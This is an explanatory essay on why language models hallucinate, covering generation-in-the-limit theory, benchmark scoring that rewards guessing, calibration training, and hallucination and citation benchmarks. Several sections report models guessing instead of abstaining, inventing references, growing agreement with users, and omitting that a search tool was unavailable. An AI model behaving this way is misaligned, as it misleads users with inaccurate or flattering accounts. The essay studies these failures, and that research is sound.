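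The theorem also implies that a model that makes few errors on arbitrary facts must have a large δ. Kalai and colleagues therefore write that a finished assistant should be poorly calibrated. They mean that its δ should be large, not that it should be overconfident, since δ compares the model's output with the distribution of real text. An assistant that abstains on every unknown birthday has a large δ because it no longer writes the way people do, but its confidence in the answers it does give can still exactly match how often they are correct.

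Assistants still guess after post-training. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. Instead of answering "I don't know", each gave a different wrong answer, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". One real meaning is the Production Guild of Great Britain. The theorems about base models can't explain this guessing, because post-training can break calibration. Kalai and colleagues attribute it mainly to tests that reward guessing.

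The counterexamples to the claim that hallucination is inevitable are limited in what they can say. The database answers only the questions on its list, and the copier never writes a new sentence. Kalai and colleagues cite separate theorems showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or be unable to produce some valid output.

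## Can a model be both varied and free of errors?

The theorems about invalid and missing output grew out of a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) described in *Language Generation in the Limit*. A *language* in this game is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences or all true statements. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list of candidates that both players know, then reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator outputs a string. It wins if, from some round on, all its outputs are valid and new. Nobody tells the generator whether its outputs are valid, and it cannot skip a turn.

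Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one method works for every countable list of candidate languages (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if it never ends). After seeing enough examples from the true language, the method produces only new strings that belong to it. This was surprising because Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that a learner who sees the same examples often cannot work out which language they come from.

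### Why generating is easier than identifying

Integers can stand in for strings. Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for every integer i, the set of integers from i upwards. Once the adversary has shown 5, the generator can safely output 6, 7, 8 and so on, because every candidate that contains 5 also contains those.

Identifying the right set is impossible. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "0 and up", which it must eventually do because that could be the answer. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "−1 and up", then shows −2, and so on. Continued forever, this process shows every integer, so the answer is "all integers" and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

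In other families, the remaining candidates may have nothing in common beyond the strings already shown, so any new string the generator produces could be invalid. The generator can't just go through the list and move on whenever an example rules out a candidate, because no valid example will ever rule out a candidate that is too large, and it will get stuck if one comes early in the list.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator is therefore designed to use narrow candidates. In round t, it takes the first t candidates and drops any that lack a string already shown. A remaining candidate is *critical* if it lies inside every remaining candidate before it, and the generator uses the last critical one to generate its output.

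Suppose the true language is number 50 on the list. Some of the 49 candidates before it may contain the whole true language. Each of the others lacks at least one string of the true language and drops out once the adversary shows that string. Once all of these have dropped out, the true language is critical and every later critical candidate is a subset of it, so all outputs are valid. But the generator never detects that it has reached this point, so it keeps moving to narrower candidates.

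### How caution narrows the output

*Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of this. Candidate i contains the numbers 1 to i and every number from 2^i upwards. Candidate 1 therefore contains all positive integers, candidate 2 lacks only 3, and candidate 3 lacks 4 to 7. The right answer is candidate 1, and the adversary counts upwards.

| Round | Number shown | Candidates left among those considered | Output |
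|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 and 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 and 4 | 16 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 and 20 | 1,048,576 |

Every output is valid, but after 20 rounds the generator has produced only 20 of the first 1,048,576 numbers, or about 0.002 percent. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* that a generator could win the game for English by writing "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on.

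### Consistency and breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a generator could stop making errors without losing variety. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) showed that this is impossible for most interesting lists of candidate languages. The paper assumes that training examples are drawn at random from the true language, instead of arriving in an order chosen by an adversary, and it considers the set of all strings the trained model could output. A model has *consistency* if the probability that this set contains an invalid string or a training example goes to zero as the training data grow. It has *breadth* if the probability that the set contains every valid string outside the training data goes to one.

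The theorem covers any generator that writes one token at a time and does a finite amount of computation for each token, which includes today's language models. No such generator can be both varied and free of errors for a list on which identification is impossible.

The sets of integers show why, at least when an adversary chooses the order of the examples. The adversary counts up from 0 until the generator can output exactly the unseen numbers from 0 up, which a generator with both qualities must eventually be able to do. The adversary then shows −1 and waits until the generator can output exactly the unseen numbers from −1 up, and so on. If the true set is all the integers, the generator keeps leaving out infinitely many negative numbers.

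A finite list of languages always allows identification, so a generator can be both varied and free of errors there. But the regular languages, which are patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, are already too rich a list for this, and human languages are far more complex. The same team extended the result to all generators in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024). If the generator may miss a finite number of strings, it can avoid errors for some further lists, but still not for the regular languages. In *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Charikar and Pabbaraju independently found a list of regular languages with a similar tradeoff.

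These definitions are very strict. A real language model gives almost every string some probability, so it has breadth and lacks consistency by definition, however rarely it makes an error. The theorem therefore can't tell a developer how many errors a lower temperature would prevent, or how much variety it would cost. (The calibration bound of Kalai and Vempala does give a rate, but only under assumptions about the data.)

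### Covering half a language

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measured a generator's breadth instead of requiring full breadth. They put the strings of a language in a fixed order, for example by importance, and measured what share of the first n strings the generator outputs before the adversary shows them. The *lower density* is the limit of the lowest values this share takes as n grows, and it is zero in the example with powers of two. Kleinberg and Wei built a generator that eventually stops making errors and always has a lower density of at least 1/8. They raised this bound to 1/2 later that year, in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*.

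Even a deterministic generator that knows the language cannot guarantee more than half of it. The generator and the adversary take turns, and the adversary can always show the most important string left, so the two split the language between them. Cai and colleagues show that a generator with nine outputs per round can reach 90 percent.

In their own method for reaching 1/2, the generator waits before considering a narrower candidate, and it doubles the waiting time whenever it changes candidate. If an example rules out its candidate, it goes back to a wider one. In the table's example, this generator soon settles on "all positive integers" and outputs nearly every number before the adversary gets to it. In general, apart from a fixed number of early losses, it loses at most about 20 of the first million strings by being on too narrow a candidate.

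This density counts the outputs of a generator that keeps learning, but a company usually releases a model at one point in its training. Kleinberg and Wei also studied what a generator could produce if it stopped learning at a given moment. They found that for some lists, any generator that picks candidates from the list and eventually stops making errors must keep returning to candidates that cover almost none of the language, even if at other times it picks candidates that cover all of it. Stopping training at one of those narrow moments would produce a model with very little variety.

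A generator with high density can still neglect a topic or style. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) arranged strings along a line or in a multidimensional space, much as language models represent text as vectors. They required good coverage of every region that contains enough of the language. On a line, the best coverage that can be guaranteed is anywhere from 0 to 1/2, depending on the candidate languages. In two or more dimensions, the best generator for one language may do worse than necessary on another, so the designer has to choose which language to favour.

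Density is also sensitive to bad data. Mehrotra and colleagues let the adversary include invalid strings and leave out valid ones. A generator can still win the original game for every countable list if the share of bad examples shrinks to zero. But if bad examples keep coming, however rare they are, it can no longer guarantee a positive density for every list. It can do so again if the share shrinks to zero and the examples are ordered roughly from easy to hard.

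### When occasional errors help

*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) sets a deadline for each string, with earlier deadlines for more important strings, and does not count late strings towards density. Under this rule, for some lists, every generator that eventually stops making errors has lower density zero, however generous the deadlines are.

Suppose candidate j contains the numbers 1 to j and all powers of two, and the list also includes the set of all positive integers. The adversary shows only powers of two for a very long time. These might be the whole language, so a generator that has to stop making errors must eventually output only powers of two. Meanwhile it misses the deadlines for 3, 5, 6, 7 and many larger numbers. The adversary can then show 3 and go back to showing only powers of two for even longer.

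A generator can avoid this if it keeps making errors, but less and less often. Ganju and colleagues prove that it can then reach a density of 1/2, provided that the deadlines grow faster than linearly with a string's rank. If string number i is due by round i², the share of errors by round t has to shrink more slowly than 1/√t, which is 0.1 percent after a million rounds. If string number i is due by round 10i, even such a generator can end up with a density of zero.

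The generator that Ganju and colleagues describe mostly follows a method that eventually stops making errors. Occasionally, it picks a candidate at random and outputs that candidate's most important unused string. They conclude that hallucination plays a fundamental role in exploration. That may be too strong for real systems, because their generator can test a guess only by outputting it. A program that could check its guesses first might explore just as widely without showing users the false ones.

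Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, studied generators whose errors need not become rarer. For every error rate above zero, they found a collection of languages for which a generator can keep errors to that share of rounds, but no smaller share. They found a similar hierarchy for combinations of error rate and density. If every infinite set of positive integers is a candidate language, no generator can guarantee even one correct string, because the adversary can leave out every number the generator names.

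All the collections in this hierarchy are uncountable, meaning they are too large to number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Languages whose strings a computer program could list form a countable collection, because programs can be numbered. The hierarchy therefore probably explains little about the error rates of real models.

### Negative examples and feedback

The generator in these games learns only from strings that the adversary presents as valid. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas show that if the generator also sees strings labelled invalid, it can achieve both consistency and breadth for every countable list. The simple method that failed before, taking the first candidate that fits all the examples, now works because a candidate that is too large contains an invalid string and is ruled out when that string appears with its label.

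Kalavasis and colleagues see this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback. The support is indirect because the proof assumes that every invalid string eventually appears with the right label. Human raters see only a tiny fraction of a model's possible errors, and they sometimes misjudge what they see.

Charikar and Pabbaraju instead let the generator check, in every round, whether a string of its choice is valid. For some lists, a fixed number of examples is then enough to generate correctly from any candidate, when no fixed number was enough before. But Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang proved in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (2025) that if the number of checks is limited, the generator still fails on every list where it would fail without them.

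In *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026) ask when a generator can determine that its output is valid. This is the closest this research comes to abstention, because a generator could withhold output until it has determined this. With the sets "i and up", a single example is enough to do so.

Suppose instead that each candidate contains all positive integers except one. The generator can win the original game by avoiding the smallest number that the adversary hasn't shown, since this will eventually be the missing one. But any number it hasn't seen could be the missing one, so if it had to be certain before answering, it would never answer.

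Questions solve this problem, since the generator can check 1, 2, 3 and so on until the answer is no. They are not enough if "all positive integers" is also a candidate. If that candidate is correct, every answer will be yes, and no finite number of yeses can rule out a missing number further on.

### Learning from a finite amount of data

Most of these guarantees do not say how many examples a generator needs before its errors stop or become rare enough. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) considers finite data and allows a small error. The strings have a fixed length, and the training examples are drawn uniformly at random from the valid strings. The model has to generate strings from nearly the same distribution, as measured by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of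 strings.

If this distance is 1 percent, at most 1 percent of the model's outputs are invalid, and the model can produce at least 99 percent of the valid strings. A model can therefore be both varied and nearly free of errors. Copying a small training set would not be enough, because it would leave out most of the valid strings.

The number of examples needed grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the candidates are. It is the size of the largest group of strings for which every combination of valid and invalid is possible. Even with enough data, the computation can take too long to be practical. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if certain digital signatures are secure, there are languages that no fast algorithm can learn to generate, since such an algorithm could be used to forge signatures.

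Learning arbitrary facts takes a great deal of data, even with unlimited computation. Suppose the valid strings give the birthdays of a million people, and any combination of dates is possible. The VC dimension is then a million, because one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. A model trained on only half of the birthdays can leave out the other half, which reduces its breadth, or guess the dates and get nearly all of them wrong. Either way, it is about 50 percent away from the true distribution.

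## Can models be trained to admit what they do not know?

After pretraining, a model answers questions about as often as people do, even when it lacks the answer. Post-training could change this, since developers can reward any behaviour they know how to score. Kalai and colleagues argue that the scoring is the problem, because most of the tests that developers compete on give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

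### Why guessing wins on most tests

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model assigns an answer a probability p of being right, giving that answer has an expected score of p points. At least one possible answer must have a probability above zero, so the best guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. On a thousand questions about birthdays that were not in its training data, a model that guesses will score about 3 points and make about 997 false statements, while a model that abstains will score nothing.

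Kalai and colleagues examined how ten popular benchmarks score abstention, such as answering "I don't know". Nine give it no credit, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (repairing software) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions). The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate each response from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a falsehood. Four of the ten use language models as graders, which can mistake a confident wrong answer for a right one. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that another specialised hallucination test would help much, because a model that learned to abstain for that test would lose points on all the others.

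The proof is about test scores, and a company could accept lower ones. Training experiments give better evidence that scoring shapes behaviour. In 2025, Linxin Song and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, and found that the models' refusals of unanswerable questions could fall by more than 80 percent. When 10 percent of the training problems were mathematics questions the team had deliberately made unanswerable, so that refusing was rewarded, the models regained much of their tendency to refuse, with little loss on solvable problems.

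### Putting a price on wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a *confidence target* to the instructions of existing tests. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with confidence p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is zero when p equals t and positive only when p is higher, so answering pays exactly when the model's confidence exceeds the target. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The 2025 preprint lists 2 points for the middle case, but its own formula gives 3.) Some human exams have worked this way. The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options, which corresponds to a target of 20 percent, the chance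 of guessing right at random.

A penalty would reverse the ranking of the older o4-mini (24 right and 75 wrong per 100 SimpleQA questions) and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini (22 right and 26 wrong). Here is how they would have scored under different targets:

| Target t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for one answer at 80% confidence | o4-mini, 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini, 100 questions |
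|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 24 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | −51 | −4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | −201 | −56 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | −651 | −212 |

The older model scores higher only when errors carry no penalty. With any of the three penalties, both models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Scoring them this way is a little unfair, because neither model was told about a penalty and they might have abstained more often if they had been.

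Kalai and colleagues therefore want the target stated openly. Researchers have penalised wrong answers before, but usually without stating the penalty in the instructions. When the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious their model should be, and no single model can be best for every penalty unless it is always right. If the instructions state the target, one model can be best for every target by abstaining whenever its confidence is below it. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration*. Testers can check it by changing the target and counting right and wrong answers, without asking the model for a probability.

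Models do not reliably admit what they do not know by default. In 2025, Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues told models how many points they would gain or lose for right answers, wrong answers and refusals, then varied the amounts. The models answered too often when the penalty for a wrong answer was high and refused too often when it was low. They did better when the researchers split the task into separate steps, such as answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score, so part of the problem was combining these skills.

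### What post-training does to calibration

A model needs some internal measure of how likely it is to be right to know when to abstain. Base models seem to have one. In OpenAI's 2023 chart of GPT-4's exam answers, the average gap between the probability the model assigned to its answers and their accuracy (the expected calibration error) rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 after reinforcement learning.

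Information about a model's uncertainty may survive post-training in distorted form. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that a model trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. Post-training had made the probabilities too extreme without scrambling them. This fix works for multiple-choice questions because each probability belongs to one answer. It is much less useful for a paragraph, where the probability of a word depends on style as well as truth.

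Users see words rather than probabilities, so later studies have mostly asked models to state their confidence. When Long Phan and colleagues released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, GPT-4o got about 3 percent of the questions right, and its stated confidence was typically off by around 90 percentage points. That gap is inflated because the organisers had kept only questions that leading models, including GPT-4o, got wrong. In a fairer test in 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. After ordinary reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, its calibration error was 0.37.

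Step-by-step reasoning has had mixed effects on models' willingness to decline questions. AbstentionBench, a 2025 study by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta, tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline, such as ones with false premises or missing information. Training for reasoning made models worse at declining by 24 percent on average. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, found opposite trends in two model families. GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with reasoning switched on, particularly on little-known facts, but DeepSeek's models did not. What developers reward when they train a model to reason probably matters more than whether it reasons.

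### Training that rewards doubt

The simplest method is to train a model on examples of itself admitting ignorance. To create them, developers ask the model many questions with known answers, keep the answers it got right, and replace the rest with "I don't know". The labels have to come from the model's own performance, because training it to say "I don't know" to questions it can answer will teach it to withhold good answers, and training it to answer questions it can't will teach it to make things up.

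In 2024, Qinyuan Cheng and colleagues used trivia questions to train a model to admit what it did not know. The model learned to decline most of the questions it could not answer, and the answers it still gave were more often right. But it also declined some questions it had been able to answer before the training. Training on pairs of better and worse responses reduced this side effect.

Reinforcement learning can penalize wrong answers directly. In *TruthRL* (2025), Zhepei Wei and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one, which amounts to a confidence target of 50 percent. Across four tests of knowledge, they reported 28.9 percent fewer hallucinations than with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. But with a fixed target, the model learns one level of caution, which is unlikely to suit both a pub quiz and a question about a drug dose.

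Damani and colleagues avoided choosing a level by having the model give an answer together with its confidence q, a number from 0 to 1. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model is right with probability p, its expected reward is highest when it states q = p, and that reward comes to p². With a 60 percent chance of being right, for example, it can expect 0.36 for saying 60 percent and only 0.20 for saying 100. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. It therefore has no reason to trade accuracy for honesty.

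The squared penalty matters because a logarithmic one, which also favours honest confidence, can grow without limit, and a model would learn to avoid it by giving wrong answers on purpose. A model that is only 50 percent sure of its best answer would score on average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points for giving it, but 0 for giving an absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero.

With the squared penalty, the calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.03, and accuracy stayed about the same. On datasets unlike the training questions, calibration also improved but was still poor. This is the most attractive of the three results because the model withholds nothing, and users or the software around the model can decide what to do with an answer given at 40 percent confidence. It is less clear whether the method carries over to long answers, since the reward depends on a program marking a single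 answer right or wrong, and a two-page biography contains dozens of claims.

### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that measures knowledge and abstention together. The researchers work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer raises the score, a wrong one lowers it by the same amount, and abstaining leaves it unchanged, so the score runs from −100 to 100.

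Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right (wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions). It measures how often the model guessed wrongly when it should have held back, not the share of all answers that are wrong. By this definition, o4-mini's hallucination rate on SimpleQA would be 99 percent, and gpt-5-thinking-mini's would be 33 percent.

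When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0, with a top score of 4.8, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. In October 2026 the company released a harder version without the questions that had become too easy. On its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 percent. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent, compared with 11 percent for Carbon.

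The published figures for Carbon and Fable 5.1 are enough to work out the rest, give or take a point for rounding:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or withheld | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 usually guesses when it does not have the answer. Out of 100 questions, it gets about 9 more right than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong. Carbon is therefore better if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one, which corresponds to a confidence target t above about 0.35. A very low hallucination rate does not guarantee that a model is useful. Argon's score is not among the three highest, which implies that it gets fewer than half of the questions right.

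These results have begun to count in a general ranking, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. According to Raschka, the current version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives a weight of 10 percent to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 percent to avoiding hallucinations on it. For a model that answers 60 percent of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 10 percent, a guess is worthwhile under those weights only if it has more than about a 59 percent chance of being right. The company's legal test is stricter and gives no credit to work that contains a serious hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. The rest of the index consists mainly of coding, science and office tasks, where abstention plays little part.

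### What the companies report

The error rates that developers report for their own models are harder to interpret, because each company chooses its own questions. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, down from 12.2 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the launch post and found that these figures had changed to 2 and 9.4 percent within hours, then changed back. OpenAI attributed changes of this kind to noise and to fixes that gave its best estimate of performance. Astra had a much lower rate than Sol in both versions, but its reported rate roughly halved and then doubled again within a day or so, so even the first digit is unreliable.

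Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini consulted, complained that OpenAI gave hardly any details of the test, not even the number of questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does state that its factual test conversations were ones that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors. OpenAI warns that error rates on such conversations will be much higher than in ordinary use. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI instead used prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations and had a language model search the web to find errors, so the two cards' results are not comparable.

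Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, separates factual hallucinations from input hallucinations, in which a model invents something about the material it was given. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an independent summary of the card, reports that Mythos Preview did better than every earlier Claude model on nearly all the honesty measures. But Fable 5.1, a newer Claude model, still guesses on most of the hard AA-Omniscience questions it cannot answer.

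A measured hallucination rate can depend more on the questions than on the model. Fan and colleagues note that, without searching the web, OpenAI's GPT-5 family had a hallucination rate of about 1 percent on LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented topics. On their own test, GPT-5 with reasoning had a rate of 64.8 percent.

### Invented references and unsupported claims

HalluHard, a test by Fan and colleagues, has 950 opening questions about law, medical guidelines, research and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks follow-up questions, for three rounds in total. Outside programming, the model being tested has to cite a source for every factual claim. A judging program extracts individual claims, finds the cited sources and reads them in full where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source does not support the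 claim. This is stricter than factual accuracy, since a true statement with the wrong source also fails.

Web search helped a great deal, but much less with the content than with the references:

| Model | Hallucination rate, all four subjects | Wrong reference, research questions | Unsupported content, research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 38.2% | 6.4% | 51.6% |
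| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Fan and colleagues suggest that models get references right more often than content because a paper's title appears in many places online, while its detailed findings may appear only in the paper. Many papers are also available only as PDF files, which the models could not open from their search results. So a model could find the right paper, cite it correctly and still make up what was in it. Search did not help everywhere. With it, GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucination rate on legal questions rose from 33.5 to 35.6 percent, and Opus 4.5's on programming questions rose from 25.7 to 29.0 percent.

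Differences of two or three points are too small to rely on, because the judging program also makes mistakes. On a sample of more than 120 claims, it agreed with human readers about content 88 percent of the time, while the two readers agreed with each other 92.5 percent of the time.

Depending on the model, between 3 and 20 percent of the wrong references in the first answer also reappeared later in the conversation. Programming showed the opposite trend, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower.

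In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about papers and artworks that were either invented or real but obscure. The models often declined to answer questions about the invented works and guessed about the obscure ones. This fits Anthropic's evidence that a partly familiar name can suppress a refusal. It is a problem for anyone who relies on models to abstain, because a user is far more likely to ask about an obscure real paper than about one that does not exist.

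These models date from late 2025, and a more recent study suggests that invented references are disappearing. Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague collected 50 widely cited findings about how language models behave, published between late 2022 and late 2025. They gave the original prompts to 20 models released from mid-2024 to late 2026. Gubailovsky (2026) describes the results in the Russian magazine TechInsider, in *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more*. Nearly half of the effects had practically vanished in newer models, after an average of about 16 months, and the newest models hardly ever cited works that do not exist. Three weaknesses had worsened, including the tendency to agree with the user.

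Repeating old prompts is a good way to find out whether an old weakness persists, but developers may have trained on those very prompts, or on ones like them. The study also asks whether a cited work exists, which is the easier half of HalluHard's test. Opus 4.5 with search already got 93 percent of its research references right, yet nearly 30 percent of its claims lacked support in the source. A reader who checks only that the reference is real would miss most of these errors. (A growing tendency to agree with users could make things worse, since a user's false premise is one more thing to agree with.)

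### Is a cautious model less useful?

In September 2025, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in The Conversation that OpenAI's proposed remedy would ruin ChatGPT as a product. He wrote that if ChatGPT answered "I don't know" to 30 percent of questions, users would soon leave for a system that sounded more confident.

Even a perfectly calibrated model loses some correct answers when it declines to answer uncertain questions. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, and its confidence is 95 percent on 40 of them, 60 percent on 30, and 10 percent on the other 30. If it answers everything, it gets 59 right and 41 wrong. If it answers only when it is at least 50 percent confident, it skips the last group, which removes 27 errors and only 3 right answers. Raising the threshold to 90 percent removes another 12 errors but also 18 right answers. The first threshold is worthwhile for nearly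 everyone, while the second makes sense for a pharmacist but not for someone trying to remember the name of a film.

Training cannot remove the trade-off between withholding wrong answers and losing correct ones, but it can reduce the number of correct answers lost. A model would lose fewer if it could separate the answers in the middle group that it is sure of from those it is not. Learning more facts would also help, because the model would have fewer answers to withhold.

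Xing's 30 percent, however, is too pessimistic as a forecast for ordinary use. Carbon withholds or only partly answers about 37 percent of the questions on AA-Omniscience, but that benchmark is difficult by design. Most of what people ask a chatbot is either well documented or not a question of fact, such as a request for a letter of condolence. A model that is unsure can also leave out the doubtful detail, ask what the user meant or offer its best guess with a warning, instead of refusing to answer. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* suggests that a model that hedges more may be more useful to journalists than one that always produces an answer.

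The commercial worry that admitting ignorance will put users off has some merit. Users notice an "I don't know" at once but may never discover that a date is false, so their complaints and ratings will tend to favor a model that invents an answer over one that admits it doesn't know.

### What search and checking leave unsolved

A model with web access can often look up a fact instead of abstaining, which is the most direct remedy when its training data lacked the fact or the model stored it badly. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly. About 3 percent of the test's own answers are thought to be wrong, so little room for improvement remains.

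SimpleQA questions have short, published answers, but questions in professional work often do not. In a study published in 2025, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering, and found that the tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. Retrieval can bring back the wrong case or an overruled one, and a model can misread the right one. Some facts are not online, and some web pages contain falsehoods that a model may repeat. Retrieval also does not help a model that miscounts the letters in a question.

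Search does not remove the incentive to guess, either. The proof about right-or-wrong grading applies however a model gets its information, so when a search finds nothing, guessing still scores better than admitting ignorance. OpenAI tests a related case by giving a model a task that needs web search, making the search tool unavailable, and counting how often the final message fails to mention that the tool was unavailable. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. That is a large improvement in admitting such gaps, although the test is very simple.

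Developers can also have a second model check the first one's output. An automatic checker that reads only the short extracts on a search results page will miss evidence deeper in a document. Fan and colleagues' program, which reads full texts, agreed with human readers about content 88 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for an older checker that read only extracts. Checkers also have gaps in their own knowledge. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well language models detect fake citations, using papers from 2021 to 2023 and then real papers from 2024 and 2025. Most of the models raised far more false alarms on the recent papers, and some flagged nearly everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, whose training data extends later, showed no such increase.

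So a checking model may report that a paper does not exist when the paper was only missing from its training data. This is the same failure to recognise ignorance that the checking was meant to catch. Looking titles up in a current database would prevent these false alarms, but it would establish only that the paper exists. A person or program would still have to read the paper to find out whether it supports the claim.

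## Can a model match a person's output exactly?

A model can't look up a letter that nobody has written yet, as it could a date. Suppose Anna is about to write to a friend whose mother has died, and a model has to write the letter before she does. It could aim for Anna's exact words, for a letter she might have written, or just for one that her friend wouldn't take for a machine's. The model has practically no chance of producing her exact words, but it could write a letter that passes as human.

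### The odds against an exact match

When a model samples text, its chance of producing a particular passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each of the passage's tokens. If the average loss is L nats per token, the chance for a passage of n tokens is

P = e^(−nL)

At OpenAI's loss of 0.76 on its own code, a model has a chance of e^−76, or about 1 in 10^33, of reproducing a typical 100-token passage exactly. A computer that had generated a billion such passages every second since the Big Bang would have less than a one in a million chance of having produced the right one.

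| Loss per token | Average probability per token | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.69 | 18% | 1 in 22 million | 1 in 10^73 | 1 in 10^734 |
| 0.76 | 47% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10^33 | 1 in 10^330 |
| 0.11 | 90% | 35% | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 10^46 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 1 in 23,000 |

The loss of 1.69 is Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of the entropy of ordinary text, so if they are right, the first row applies even to a perfect predictor. Some passages are much easier to predict than average. A model has a far better chance of exactly matching a standard copyright notice than a page of somebody's diary.

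Greedy decoding improves the odds of an exact match, but not by enough to matter. It reproduces a passage only if the writer chose the model's top token every time. If the top token is right 80 percent of the time and the misses are independent, the chance of matching 100 tokens in a row is about 1 in 5 billion.

Models do produce exact matches when they don't have to predict anyone's choices. The model may have memorized the passage, as Llama 3.1 70B has memorized *Harry Potter*, and then each token can have a probability close to 1. The passage may be in the prompt, so the model only has to copy it. Or the task may have one right answer, so a person and a model that both multiply 17 by 24 correctly will write 408. Anna's letter fits none of these cases unless she has already written it.

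### How well people match themselves

If Anna lost her letter and wrote it again the next day, the two versions would differ, so it would be unfair to expect a model to match Anna better than she matches herself. Surveys make this consistency easy to measure, because people choose from a few options and researchers can ask them again later. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), people's agreement with their own answers from two weeks earlier is becoming the natural reference point for "digital twins", models set up to answer as a particular person.

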